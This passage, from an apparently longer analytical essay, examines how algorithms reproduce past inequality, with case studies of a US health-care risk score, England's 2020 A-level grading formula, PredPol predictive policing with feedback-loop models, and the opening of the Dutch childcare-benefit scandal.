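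The network's predictions matched reported pain better than the grades did even within racial groups, which is evidence against the possibility that it was identifying a patient's race from the X-ray and predicting pain from that. At least part of the unexplained pain therefore seems to have a physical source that the grades miss. More than half of the gap remains unexplained, and the researchers could not say what the network was detecting.

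Pierson's experiment is weaker evidence about the effect of the target alone than the experiment on spending. Obermeyer and colleagues compared models that differed only in their target, whereas Pierson's team mainly compared a neural network with human graders. The network's results also depended on the mix of patients in its training data. When the team removed all Black patients, the network's predictions explained only 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the human grades did, compared with an average of 4.9 times for racially mixed training sets of the same size.

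The new target could affect treatment, because surgeons are more likely to replace knees with worse grades. In a simulation that required severe pain and severe arthritis for surgery, replacing the grade with the network's score raised the share of Black patients' knees that might qualify from 11% to 22%. Nobody tested whether surgeons would follow the score or whether the extra operations would help. The score was also only a rough predictor of an individual's pain. It explained 16% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the grades.

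### Repairs and evaluations since 2019

Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the algorithm's manufacturer once they had their results. The company repeated the analysis on its own data from about 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed the problem. By one measure, Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores.

The researchers and the company then tried a target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, without changing the rest of the system. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. This reduction came from a test and had not yet reached patients, though they hoped to include similar improvements in a future version. Five years later, *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* still described spending as a common target for algorithms in these programmes, but it drew on the 2019 study and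 did not survey vendors.

The case attracted political and scientific attention. In 2020 Congress asked the federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality to review health algorithms that use race and ethnicity, according to *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias*. In 2022 *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* included a question about whether a model's target is an appropriate proxy for patients' needs.

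*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) presents a method called AEquity and applies it to the same choice among total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions as prediction targets. The study used a sample of 1,024 patients, about 3% of the available data, and reports that small samples are enough to identify the least biased target. If this holds elsewhere, a hospital could check a target for bias before building a full model.

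Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, re-examined the 2019 case using artificial patient records that the original researchers had released. They converted the commercial score into a prediction of chronic conditions and grouped patients by the features that best predicted illness. On average, the score predicted 1.35 conditions per patient, close to the true figure of 1.36. But it predicted 0.78 too few per patient for the third of the records with high blood pressure and many earlier illnesses, and too many for healthier groups.

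The racial gap has two sources. Black patients were more likely to belong to the underestimated group, which contained 49% of their records and 33% of white patients' records. Within that group, the score also underestimated Black patients' conditions by 0.61 more than white patients'. Some of the harm therefore came from underestimating the conditions of very sick people of both races, and correcting only for race would not remove that part.

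Modenesi and colleagues also trained their own models, one to predict illness and one to predict cost. The illness model had a much smaller racial gap, which agrees with the original study. The cost model also overestimated women's conditions by 0.73 more than men's, while the commercial score showed only a small difference of this kind. Because the released records are synthetic, these figures may not hold for the original patients.

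More accurate cost predictions can be more dangerous when they are used in place of medical need. *A Machine Learning Model to Improve Risk Adjustment Accuracy in Medicare*, from March 2026, describes a model called Franklin that predicts costs much more accurately than HCC, the existing method. Franklin placed 15.8% of Black beneficiaries in the lowest tenth of predicted cost, while HCC placed 10.1% there. The share whose actual spending was in the lowest tenth was 16.0%, so Franklin's prediction was closer.

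It is meant for risk adjustment, which sets payments based on members' expected costs. If a hospital used the same forecasts to choose patients for extra care, and low spending partly reflected poor access, more accurate forecasts would push more people like Ruth to the bottom of the list. *From Data to Wisdom* (2026) makes the same point, that a cost forecast can inform insurance prices and still be a poor way to decide who would benefit from more care.

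A replacement target needs checking too. *RISED* (2026), a framework for testing medical AI before hospitals use it, requires a measure of need that is not derived from the training target and that a clinician could defend. Without this rule, an auditor could use spending to measure need and rate the cost model highly for predicting spending. If no suitable measure exists, the framework does not issue a pass or a fail on equity and treats the result as a reason to find one.

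Counts of chronic conditions only partly solve the problem, because a condition enters the records only after someone diagnoses it. If Ruth's doctors have found only three of her five illnesses, a model trained on diagnoses will still underestimate her need. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) examines a similar difficulty in predicting acute coronary syndrome, an emergency in which the heart gets too little blood. Researchers know the true outcome only for patients whom doctors decided to test. Blood test results are also available only for patients who were tested, so the 2019 study may have understated how ill some Black patients were.

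There is much less evidence about language models. *Health Insurance Coverage Rule Interpretation Corpus* (2025), which provides data for models that judge insurance appeals, warns that such models may learn the bias in past decisions. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine*, a 2026 review, cautions that a proxy outcome may measure access to care instead of disease. Neither measured whether a language model used in clinics underestimates the needs of patients who have received less care. The remedy might also be harder to apply to language models, because a model trained on millions of documents has no single cost variable that its developers can replace.

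### The five questions

The system's predictions matched past spending closely for both Black and white patients, so it reproduced the inequality in spending without noticeably amplifying it. However, it carried that inequality into a new decision, where low spending on Black patients became a reason to leave them out of a programme that could have given them more care. The study did not compare the scores with how the hospital had chosen patients before, so it does not show whether the system also reproduced those earlier choices.

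We can't tell from either study whether the algorithm was worse than the people it replaced. The doctors made only a small correction to the algorithm's choices, but they were reviewing patients it had already ranked, so this reveals little about whom they would have chosen without it. The pain model explained the racial gap better than radiologists' grades did, but it did not replace radiologists in a clinic.

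Ruth could not notice or contest the problem, because she would have no reason to suspect that she had ranked below someone healthier. The hospital had the cost data and medical records needed to find the problem, and the manufacturer could confirm it if asked. Outsiders rarely get both kinds of data along with an algorithm's scores, which is partly why this study was unusual.

The manufacturer helped design a fix that removed most of the measured bias without requiring a new type of algorithm. But selecting patients more fairly does not guarantee that they receive fairer care. *AI and the Reproduction of Health Inequity*, a 2026 analysis of the case, points out that enrolment also depends on trust, language and whether staff can reach the patient, so hospitals need to track who receives help. Changing what the algorithm predicts would also not compensate patients whom the programme had already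 passed over.

It is unclear whether the software made the practice of ranking patients by cost last longer or spread wider. The software reached 70 million patients a year in the United States, according to slides in SCAN Health Plan's *dissecting algorithmic bias*, but hospitals without it might have ranked patients by cost anyway, using another product or a spreadsheet.

The disparity could plausibly sustain itself. Care-management programmes increase some kinds of spending, such as primary care and help at home, so Helen's place in a programme this year could raise her predicted cost next year while Ruth's stays low. Obermeyer and colleagues did not test for this feedback loop. They had three years of data from one hospital and no comparison with similar hospitals that chose patients differently, so their 2019 study establishes that the algorithm passed on a disparity, but not that it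 made the disparity last longer. Pierson's team did not observe their model in use, and neither study examined whether clinicians lose skill when they rely on a score.

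## School grades in England in 2020: a formula that repeated each school's past results

In the summer of 2020 Ofqual, which regulates exams in England, used a fixed statistical formula to calculate most A-level grades from each school's past results. The formula was not a system that learns, and anyone with a calculator could apply it to a class. It is still a useful example of faithful reproduction because the full formula is public, which is rarely true of commercial systems like the one that ranked Helen above Ruth.

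### What ministers asked for

Most pupils take A levels at 18, and universities use the grades to decide whom to admit. On 18 March 2020, to slow the spread of coronavirus, the Education Secretary cancelled that summer's A level exams and the GCSEs that pupils take at 16. Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) reports that on 31 March he directed the regulator to treat all schools by the same method and, as far as possible, to keep the distribution of grades similar to that of earlier years.

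Teachers sent in the grade they thought each pupil would most likely have got and ranked the pupils in each subject. For larger classes, which contained most pupils, the formula used the rankings but not these grades. Earlier research had found that teachers predicted about half of grades correctly, overestimated a third and underestimated a sixth, but were much better at putting pupils in order. Some schools would also grade more generously than others, and there was no time to train teachers to a common standard.

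Ofqual knew that any method would give some pupils the wrong grade. It wrote that marking down a significant proportion of pupils would have far more serious consequences than marking them up, because the grades were meant to let people move on. It still chose to hold national results roughly steady, and to be lenient where it could.

### How the formula worked

For each subject at each school, the formula forecast what share of the class should get a given grade or better:

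P = c + r(q − p)

- **P** is the forecast share for this year's class.
- **c** is the share of the school's pupils who reached that grade in the subject in recent years, usually the last three at A level.
- **q** is the share of this year's class who would reach it if they did as well as pupils across the country with similar GCSE results.
- **p** is the same calculation for the school's past pupils.
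- **r** is the share of pupils whose GCSE results the exam boards could find. They worked this out for past pupils and for this year's class, and used the lower figure.

If this year's class did exactly as well at GCSE as earlier classes, q equals p and the forecast is the school's past results.

Suppose a school enters 20 pupils for biology. Of the 60 pupils who took the subject there in the previous three years, none got an A* (the top grade), three got an A, and three failed. This year's class did somewhat better at GCSE than those pupils had. The exam boards can find GCSE results for 57 of the 60 past pupils and 18 of the current 20, so r is 0.9.

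| Grade or better | c | p | q | P | Pupils out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A* | 0% | 1% | 3% | 1.8% | 0 |
| A | 5% | 6% | 10% | 8.6% | 2 |
| B | 20% | 22% | 30% | 27.2% | 5 |
| C | 50% | 52% | 60% | 57.2% | 11 |
| D | 80% | 81% | 86% | 84.5% | 17 |
| E | 95% | 95% | 97% | 96.8% | 19 |

Amina is top of the class, and her teacher expects her to get an A*. But the formula allots A*s to 1.8% of the 20 pupils, which is about a third of a pupil and rounds down to none, so she gets an A. Ben is ranked last. His teacher expects him to just get an E, but the formula allows the class only 19 passes, so he fails.

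Amina's own GCSE results hardly help her. Suppose they put her in the top tenth of the country. In the figures Ofqual used to illustrate the method, 36% of such pupils got an A* in the subject. Her results raise the forecast for the whole class, but the formula doesn't calculate her own chance of an A*. If she had been top of a class of 20 at a school where one pupil in ten usually got an A*, she would almost certainly have got one.

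Finally, the exam boards moved the grade boundaries nationally so that each subject's results came close to a national forecast. This could change the grades of pupils near a boundary, but in this example Amina's and Ben's grades stay the same.

The formula also made no allowance for schools that were improving. Ofqual reasonably argued that steady improvement is rare, since only 0.8% of schools had beaten the national change in GCSE results in both 2015 and 2016. But the formula could still be badly wrong about those few schools, and about an unusually good pupil at any school.

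### The exemption for small classes

A few past results are a poor guide to what the next pupil will get, so the exam boards relied more on teachers' grades when numbers were small. They measured size by the harmonic mean of the number of pupils in the 2020 class and the number of past pupils counted, an average that stays close to the smaller number. Pupils received the teacher's grades when this figure was below 5, the formula's grades when it was above 15, and a blend of the two in between.

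Amina's class scores 30, so her teacher's grades have no weight. A class of 8 with 24 past pupils scores 12, which gives the teacher's grades a weight of 30%. A class of 3 with 9 past pupils scores 4.5 and keeps its teacher's grades. Since teachers tended to be generous, pupils in small classes had an advantage.

The exemption favoured some subjects far more than others. Teachers' grades were kept at 72% of the schools and colleges offering Latin and 70% of those offering German, but at only 9% of those offering maths and 8% of those offering psychology. Among pupils with GCSE records, the share getting an A or better was 19.7 percentage points above the national forecast in Latin, 15.8 points above in German and 0.4 points above in maths.

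The effect is clear among pupils who took both maths and further maths, which usually has smaller classes. In 2019, 73.3% of them got a higher grade in maths than in further maths. In 2020, only 57.4% did.

Ofqual expected this and considered lowering everybody else's grades to keep the national total level. It decided against doing so because the generosity shown to smaller classes would then have harmed pupils in larger ones. Pupils in larger classes were still at a disadvantage by comparison, but the exemption did not lower their grades.

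### Whose grades fell

The formula lowered 39.1% of the A-level grades that teachers had submitted, or about 280,000. It lowered 35.6% by one grade, 3.3% by two and 0.2% by three or more, and it raised only 2.2%.

Results by type of school were uneven. These are the percentages of grades at A or above, with the formula's grades used for 2020:

| Type of school or college | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
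| Independent (fee-paying) | 45.8 | 43.9 | 48.6 |
| Comprehensive | 21.3 | 19.8 | 21.8 |
| Academy | 24.9 | 23.6 | 25.3 |
| Selective state school | 37.5 | 36.0 | 37.2 |
| Sixth-form and further education college | 21.6 | 20.5 | 20.8 |

Independent schools gained 4.7 points in a year, while the colleges gained 0.3 and stayed below their 2018 level. Small classes probably explain much of this, since independent schools tend to have more of them, but these figures don't separate class size from other differences. The advantage disappears at grade C or above, where independent schools gained 2.3 points and comprehensives 2.5.

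Ofqual also compared results by sex, ethnicity, first language, special educational needs, eligibility for free school meals and socio-economic status, and found no evidence of bias. The share of grades at A or above rose from 20.0% to 21.0% among the third of pupils with the lowest socio-economic status, and from 27.6% to 28.3% among the highest third. But among pupils eligible for free school meals, who come from poor families, it fell from 18.1% to 18.0%, while among other pupils it rose from 24.2% to 25.1%. The eligible pupils' average GCSE results had also fallen slightly, which may explain this.

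This analysis tested whether the gaps between groups were about the same as in 2018 and 2019. A formula built to repeat past results should pass almost automatically, just as a perfect copy scores zero on Hall and colleagues' measure of bias amplification. Passing shows that the formula added little inequality between groups, but not whether the old gaps were fair. Group averages also hide what happened to Amina, because a gain for a pupil of the same background elsewhere offsets her loss.

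### Withdrawal after four days

Pupils received their A-level grades on 13 August. On 17 August, after protests, the government and Ofqual abandoned the formula. Pupils would instead get the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated one. The same rule applied to GCSE results, which came out on 20 August.

Publishing the method beforehand had not stopped it. Ofqual had outlined the model at an event on 21 July, according to *Comparing the awarded grades in June 2020 with other calculations* (2020), a guide from ASCL, a union of school leaders. Few people can tell from an equation that they will lose a university place because of it. When the grades arrived, everyone affected found out on the same morning, had places at stake, and could compare experiences with thousands of others.

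They also had other grades to compare the results with. Schools had been told not to reveal the grades they submitted while teachers were still deciding them, but on results day every school had both the submitted grades and the final ones. Pupils applying to university also had predicted grades. The regulator published the number of grades it had lowered on the same day as the results, so nobody had to spend years collecting cases to prove a pattern.

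Ministers could reverse the decision quickly because the exam boards already had teachers' estimated grades. If teachers had supplied only rankings, ministers would have had no grades to replace the formula's.

Statistics affect grades in ordinary years too, with far less protest. Exam boards use forecasts based on pupils' earlier results to help decide how many marks earn an A. This use is much milder, because the forecasts are applied nationally and pupils' own exam papers determine their order. But a pupil who misses an A because a boundary moved by two marks never sees the grade she would otherwise have had. Protests are also much harder to organise when harm falls on scattered families over several years, as it did in the Dutch welfare scandal.

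### The case for the formula

The formula kept grades close to the previous year's, as ministers had asked. In 2019, 25.2% of A-level grades were A or above. Teachers' grades would have raised this to 37.7% in 2020, but the formula held it to 27.6%. Between 2018 and 2019, the figure had changed by only about one percentage point.

Teachers could have produced such a jump without cheating. Nearly all of those Ofqual interviewed said they had submitted the grade a pupil should have been able to achieve, without allowing for the few pupils each year who have a bad exam day. Each of those grades might be defensible, but the pupils could not all have achieved them.

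Grade inflation also harms pupils, though they are harder to identify. Pupils from 2019 would compete for some of the same jobs and university places with grades from a stricter year. Dropping the formula also meant that, within 2020, pupils with careful teachers could again lose out to pupils with generous ones. TeachingTimes' *Student level equalities analyses for GCSE and A level* reports that 6,300 GCSE entries, mostly from private schools, may have received disproportionately high grades.

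No student could receive a final grade below their teacher's, so at least 37.7% of final A-level grades must have been A or above. Ofqual's *Equalities analysis interactive report* dates the return to pre-pandemic standards to summer 2023. The return took three years partly because of the reversal and partly because the pandemic also led ministers to cancel the 2021 exams.

According to Ofqual's *An evaluation of centre assessment grades from summer 2020*, teachers' grades raised results most at schools with weaker past results, probably because those schools had the most room to rise. Tying grades to past results would therefore have reduced the teachers' grades most at these schools. It is impossible to know whether the reductions would have removed teachers' optimism or real achievement, because the pupils never sat the exams.

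Later analysis found that pupils' backgrounds made little difference overall under either method. Education Business' *Poorer pupils not disadvantaged by exam outcomes* (2020) reports that the calculated grades would have followed the usual links between background and results slightly more closely than the final grades did. That favours the formula only if grades should follow those links.

### The five questions

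The formula matched past practice very closely for whole schools, apart from those with small classes, but not for individual pupils. An exam lets a pupil do better than anyone at her school has ever done, whereas the formula used the school's record to limit her grade. A system can therefore reproduce an institution's results faithfully and still take away a chance that the old process gave individuals.

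The formula was probably worse than the exams it replaced. In tests on 2019 data that left out the smallest classes, it put more than 90% of pupils within one grade of their real result in 51 of 55 A-level subjects. But those tests assumed that schools had ranked their pupils correctly, and one grade can decide a university place. The formula graded more strictly than teachers did, and more consistently between schools. Nobody can know whether the formula or the teachers were right more often about individual pupils.

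Ofqual dropped the formula before GCSE results came out, so the practice did not last longer or spread further. Had Ofqual used the formula again the next year, the grades it produced in 2020 could have become part of each school's record, starting a feedback loop.

Pupils, parents and teachers noticed at once, which is strong evidence against the idea that harm from faithful reproduction always goes unseen. It also supports Davidson's and Jedlička's expectation that people will resist. But the conditions for noticing and resisting were unusually good: the harm came on one day, the people affected could compare their result with another grade and knew what they stood to lose, and the method and the number of lowered grades were public. Ruth, who wasn't chosen to get a nurse and didn't know she might have had one, had none of these advantages.

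The correction took four days, and some of the harm fell on others. Pearson, which runs the vocational BTEC qualifications, withheld its results the day before they were due so that it could regrade them in line with the new A-level and GCSE grades. Universities had spent those four days filling places using the old grades, so students whose grades rose on Monday could not always get back the places they had lost on Thursday.

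## Predictive policing: when a system's output becomes its next data

Ofqual dropped its formula before its grades could enter schools' records and affect later forecasts. Police forecasting software can take in new records every day, and some of those records exist only because a forecast led an officer to a particular street.

*Place-based* crime prediction forecasts where crimes will happen, not who will commit them. PredPol, the best-known American product of this kind, divided a city into squares and used only the type, place and time of past crimes. Its algorithm came from models of earthquakes. Each crime raises the forecast for its square, and the effect then fades:

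λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

- **λ(t)** is the forecast rate of crime in the square at time t.
- **μ** is the square's background rate.
- **tᵢ** is the time of an earlier crime there, and Σ adds up the effects of all of them.
- **θ** is the number of further crimes that each crime is expected to set off.
- **ω** is how quickly the effect fades.

The squares with the highest forecasts go on the day's patrol map.

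The formula needs data on every crime, but police have data only on the crimes they record. Residents report some crimes, and officers discover others on patrol. A burglary victim has a reason to call the police, while somebody taking drugs at home does not, so records of drug crime depend heavily on where officers look.

### The Oakland simulation

In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) tested what PredPol's published algorithm would do with skewed police records. To estimate drug use independently of those records, they built a *synthetic population*, a list of imaginary residents that matched the make-up of Oakland, California. They then used a 2011 national health survey to estimate how many people in each part of the city used illegal drugs.

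Estimated drug use was fairly even across Oakland, but in 2010 two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as places outside them. Given the city's drug-crime records, the algorithm mostly flagged areas that were already over-represented in them. In 2011, it would have targeted Black residents at roughly twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups' estimated drug use was similar.

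That result involves no feedback, since patrols in the first simulation discover no new crime. Lum and Isaac then assumed that officers would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added the extra crimes to its data. The gap between the forecasts for targeted squares and those for the rest kept growing. The simulation shows what would happen if patrols found more crime, but the 20% was an assumption rather than a measurement.

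According to Mic's *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, PredPol objected that it deliberately did not forecast drug crime, because police can enforce drug laws selectively. The study also used none of the company's actual predictions (The Markup, 2021). Lum replied in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the human rights research group HRDAG, that drug crime was a useful test because police records could be compared with health surveys. That is a good reason to study drug crime, but burglary records may be much less skewed.

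Another objection was that people do not always take drugs where they live. Lum answered that about 65% of the incidents were for possession rather than dealing, and that most drug use happens indoors, in homes or at social gatherings. She added that the feedback result would hold even if the map of drug use were wrong, because the extra incidents police find in targeted places would skew even a set of records that started out representative.

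### Why the records do not correct themselves

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models where such a loop leads using an urn of coloured balls. One officer covers two districts, here called Eastside and Westside. The urn starts with one red ball for each past crime record from Eastside and one black ball for each from Westside.

1. Each day, somebody draws a ball at random. The officer goes to Eastside if it is red and to Westside if it is black.
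2. The officer finds a crime with probability a in Eastside or b in Westside. These are the true crime rates.
3. The ball goes back into the urn. If the officer found a crime, another ball of the same colour goes in too.

Suppose the urn now holds E red balls and W black ones. A new Eastside record requires both a red ball and a find, which has probability a × E/(E + W). For Westside the probability is b × W/(E + W). The chance that the next new record comes from Eastside is therefore:

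aE / (aE + bW)

If the districts have equal crime, a and b cancel and leave E/(E + W), which is Eastside's share of the old records. On average, new records arrive in the same proportions as the old ones, so they cannot correct a skew in the old records.

If Westside has even slightly more crime, the expression is always smaller than E/(E + W), no matter how the patrols are currently divided. So Eastside's share tends to fall with every new record until it reaches zero.

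A hypothetical city makes 1,000 patrols a month and divides them between two districts according to the number of crimes patrols found in each the previous month. It starts with 60 crime records from Eastside and 40 from Westside. The table shows the average number of patrols in each district, first when a patrol has a 10% chance of finding a crime in either district, and then when the chance is 11% in Westside and still 10% in Eastside.

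| Month | Equal crime: Eastside / Westside | Slightly more crime in Westside: Eastside / Westside |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 / 400 | 600 / 400 |
| 2 | 600 / 400 | 577 / 423 |
| 6 | 600 / 400 | 482 / 518 |
| 12 | 600 / 400 | 345 / 655 |
| 24 | 600 / 400 | 143 / 857 |
| 36 | 600 / 400 | 51 / 949 |

If Eastside and Westside have equal crime, 600 patrols find 60 crimes in Eastside and 400 find 40 in Westside, so the system divides patrols the same way the next month. The initial gap persists but doesn't grow. A police chief who checked the forecast against new records would find it correct every month.

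When crime is slightly unequal, patrols become far more unequal. Dividing patrols in proportion to crime would put 476 in Eastside and 524 in Westside. The patrols come close to that division in month 6 but keep shifting toward Westside until it has almost all of them, even though crime differs by only one point.

Chance matters too, especially when records are few. If crime is equal and the urn starts with 6 red balls and 4 black ones, Eastside's long-run share of patrols has a 95% chance of settling between 30% and 86%. If the urn starts with 60 red and 40 black, the range narrows to between 50% and 69%.

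Ensign and colleagues prove that with rates of 10% and 11%, the urn eventually sends every patrol to the district with more crime, but this can take a very long time. If the urn keeps every old record and starts at 60 and 40, it takes roughly 65,000 patrols for Westside to draw level, or about 178 years at one a day. The city in the table shifts much faster because it discards records older than a month. Real software also discards old records. In Ensign and colleagues' simulations, PredPol's algorithm learned from the previous 180 days.

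Those simulations divided patrols between the two parts of Oakland with the most recorded drug crime. The part with more crime should have received 56.7% of patrols. An urn model that gradually discarded old balls ended up sending every patrol there. With PredPol's algorithm, the split varied wildly from run to run and did not settle on the correct share.

### Residents' reports and a correction

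So far, the urn contains only crimes that patrols find. Residents can also report crimes in a district that no officer visits, and including these reports weakens the loop. If reports count as much as crimes found by patrols in the 10% and 11% example, Eastside settles at 46.4% of patrols, close to the correct 47.6%. The error is larger when the districts differ more in crime. For the two Oakland areas, the same calculation gives the busier one about 60% of patrols instead of the correct 56.7%.

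This assumes that residents everywhere report the same proportion of crimes. People who distrust the police may report a smaller share, in which case the software would send too few patrols to their neighborhoods.

Ensign and colleagues also propose a correction that gives a crime found by patrol less weight the more likely a patrol was to be there. In the first month of the unequal example, patrols find 60 crimes in Eastside and 44 in Westside. Dividing each count by the district's share of patrols gives 60/0.6 = 100 and 44/0.4 = 110, and these are in the true ratio of crime. Reports do not need this adjustment because they do not depend on where the officer went.

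The researchers' own filter discards discovered crimes at random. If a district receives 90% of the patrols, the filter drops 90% of the crimes discovered there. With it, PredPol's forecasts fluctuated around the correct division. A police force could apply the filter without seeing the vendor's code, as long as it recorded how likely its patrols had been to go to each district.

The correction removes the effect of officers visiting one district more often, but not of their behaving differently there. If officers search twice as many people per patrol in Eastside, they will find more crime per visit, and the corrected figures will still make Eastside look worse. The model also assumes that patrols never prevent crime. If they do, residents of a heavily patrolled district will have fewer crimes to report, and the forecasts may shift toward other districts. This would be an example of the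 balancing feedback that Jedlička thinks the gradual disempowerment papers neglect.

### The Los Angeles trial

*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) looked for racial bias in a randomized experiment with real patrols. According to The Markup, PredPol's founders carried out this research, so they had an interest in the result. But a randomized experiment is much stronger evidence about actual policing than a simulation.

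The experiment ran in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, officers received a map with 20 boxes, each 500 feet square, and were encouraged to patrol them in their spare time. The boxes came from either the algorithm or a human crime analyst, chosen at random, and the officers did not know which. The maps targeted burglary, car theft and theft from cars. The comparison covered 249 algorithm days and 261 analyst days.

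Brantingham and colleagues found no significant difference in the racial make-up of arrests between analyst days and algorithm days (p = 0.70). In the Southwest division, for example, Black people made up 66% of the arrests counted on analyst days and 67% on algorithm days. The total number of arrests did not differ significantly in any division either.

Inside the boxes, arrests rose sharply:

| Division | Arrests, analyst's boxes | Arrests, algorithm's boxes | Arrests per 100 crimes, analyst | Arrests per 100 crimes, algorithm |
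|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 33 | 61 | 14.9 | 8.5 |
| North Hollywood | 34 | 57 | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Southwest | 102 | 208 | 10.3 | 10.7 |

The algorithm chose places with more reported crime, and arrests per crime stayed about the same or fell, which fits the researchers' explanation that arrests rose because there was more crime. The change could still have mattered to people who lived in the boxes. In Southwest's boxes, arrests of Black people rose from 71 to 158, while arrests of white people stayed at 6. The test again found no significant change in racial make-up (p = 0.40), but with so few arrests it could have missed a moderate one. The division-wide comparison includes thousands of arrests, but it is a weak test of what happened inside the boxes because only about 6% of the arrests on algorithm days took place there.

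A bigger limitation is that the study uses human analysts as its baseline. It shows that the algorithm's maps led to much the same racial pattern as the analysts' maps, but not that either pattern was fair. If analysts were already sending too many patrols to Black neighbourhoods, an algorithm that did the same would look no worse than they did. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis cannot show whether the arrests were biased.

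Arrests also made up only 1.6% of the department's contacts with the public, which numbered about 1.5 million a year. The researchers thought it improbable that stops and searches had risen without affecting arrests, but they had too little data to rule it out.

The trial also could not easily have detected a feedback loop. The two kinds of map alternated in the same divisions, so if patrols on algorithm days had distorted the records, the analysts would have used those records too, and a slow drift would have affected both sides of the comparison. Any loop was probably weak, because the public had reported most of the crimes the algorithm used. Brantingham and colleagues warn that pessimism may be justified if a system uses arrests or offences that police pursue at their discretion. Lum and Isaac largely agree with them on this point.

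The benefits were also uncertain. At the average amount of patrol time, crime fell by 7.4% with the algorithm's maps and 3.5% with the analysts'. Only the first drop was statistically significant, and the estimates were too imprecise to show that the algorithm reduced crime more. But CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department site that rates crime programmes, presents the 7.4% as a reduction compared with the analysts' patrols.

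### What the law bans and what police use now

The Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol in 2020, citing budget pressure. The company, by then called Geolitica, closed at the end of 2023.

Some police forces also forecast which people will be involved in crime. In late 2013, a Chicago police commander visited Robert McDaniel, a 22-year-old, to warn him not to commit further crimes. Lum and Isaac report that he had no violent record and was on a list of about 400 people that the police had compiled partly from arrest data.

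Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that rely solely on profiling or on personality traits and characteristics, which can include nationality, address and debts, to predict whether a person will commit a crime. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* (2025) give the example of a system that predicts terrorism from a person's age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status. A system that also uses another factor falls outside the ban only if that factor is real, substantial and meaningful.

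The ban would not cover PredPol's maps. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 25*, a law firm's summary, explains that the guidelines exclude predictions about places unless somebody uses the location data to profile a person. A police force in the EU could therefore run the feedback loop that the urn model describes without breaching the ban.

Systems that support a human assessment of a suspect are also legal if that assessment is based on objective facts about a crime, but they count as high-risk. They must meet extra requirements, including oversight by trained people. A 2026 amendment postponed these rules, according to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*. About a year after the bans took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* noted that no regulator had announced any enforcement.

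Problems can come to light without the ban, as they did in the Netherlands. The Commission's guidelines cite OxRec, a Dutch probation tool that predicts reoffending, as an example of the opportunities such systems offer. An investigation later found that OxRec had misjudged the risk in a quarter of cases and relied on outdated data. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that the justice ministry told the probation service to adjust the tool or stop using it.

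Police interest in forecasting has outlasted PredPol. In February 2026, researchers at the University of South Florida began a pilot with the police in Sarasota to forecast crime and help place patrols in real time, according to *Камери, алгоритми й поліція*, an article on the Ukrainian news site 24 Канал. The article also describes a wider shift from forecasting to investigative uses, such as searching video and linking vehicles to their owners. In June 2026, the British government launched PoliceAI, a national centre with £75 million over three years to develop and test AI for the police in England and Wales.

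Techdirt's *predictive policing* page relays a September 2026 investigation by 404 Media, which found that US Border Patrol units analyse Americans' financial activity and pass intelligence to local police. Officers then stop drivers whom nobody suspects of a specific crime. If the results of those stops feed back into the analysis, the urn model would apply to kinds of people instead of districts, and no reports from residents would weaken the feedback loop.

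Evidence about these newer systems lags behind their use. The Oakland simulation and the Los Angeles trial both concern an algorithm from the early 2010s, so neither can show whether a system that combines bank records, cameras and police files treats people fairly.

### The five questions

In Oakland, the algorithm would have closely followed a skewed pattern of drug enforcement, and feedback could have amplified the skew. In Los Angeles, it produced roughly the same racial pattern of arrests as the analysts did. These results are compatible because the algorithm used data on different kinds of crime in the two cities.

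There is no good evidence that PredPol was more biased than the analysts it replaced. Lum and Isaac note that human analysts often used the same data and that this often led to discriminatory policing too. An analyst who sends patrols wherever earlier patrols made arrests creates the same feedback loop as the software.

The urn model explains how a practice could become entrenched but does not show that software entrenched one. Showing that would require following similar districts for years, some with the software and some without. The Los Angeles trial was too short and too mixed to do this. Software could make matters worse if it followed the records more strictly than a person would, or better if the police applied the correction.

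People in a heavily patrolled district can see the officers but not the undetected crime elsewhere, so they would struggle to prove that the patrols were misplaced. Lum and Isaac needed a survey from outside the police to do so. Organised scrutiny is still possible. The Independent Institute's *Cities Should Look At Los Angeles' History of Big Data Policing* reports that a civilian oversight committee questioned whether the Los Angeles programme disproportionately targeted Black and Latino residents.

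Los Angeles used the software for years before dropping it. Cancelling the contract does not correct the crime records, which still over-represent the places where officers spent their time, and the next analyst or product will start with the same records.

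## Welfare fraud in the Netherlands: from harsh enforcement to an attempt at a fair model

Benefit inspectors, like police on patrol, find problems only where they look. In the Netherlands, the tax authority used a risk model to help choose which parents to check for errors in their childcare benefit. Many of those parents faced ruinous demands for repayment, and the scandal brought down the Dutch government in 2021. Amsterdam had meanwhile begun to build a model for checking welfare applications, hoping it would treat everyone fairly. The city abandoned the model in November 2023, after a live pilot.

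### How a small error could cost the whole benefit

Parents claim the childcare benefit by estimating their own income, and the tax authority pays them before checking the claim. If a later check finds a problem, they must return money they may already have spent. Michiel van Nispen (2024), who chaired a parliamentary inquiry into fraud policy, said this arrangement pushed large financial risks onto the public.

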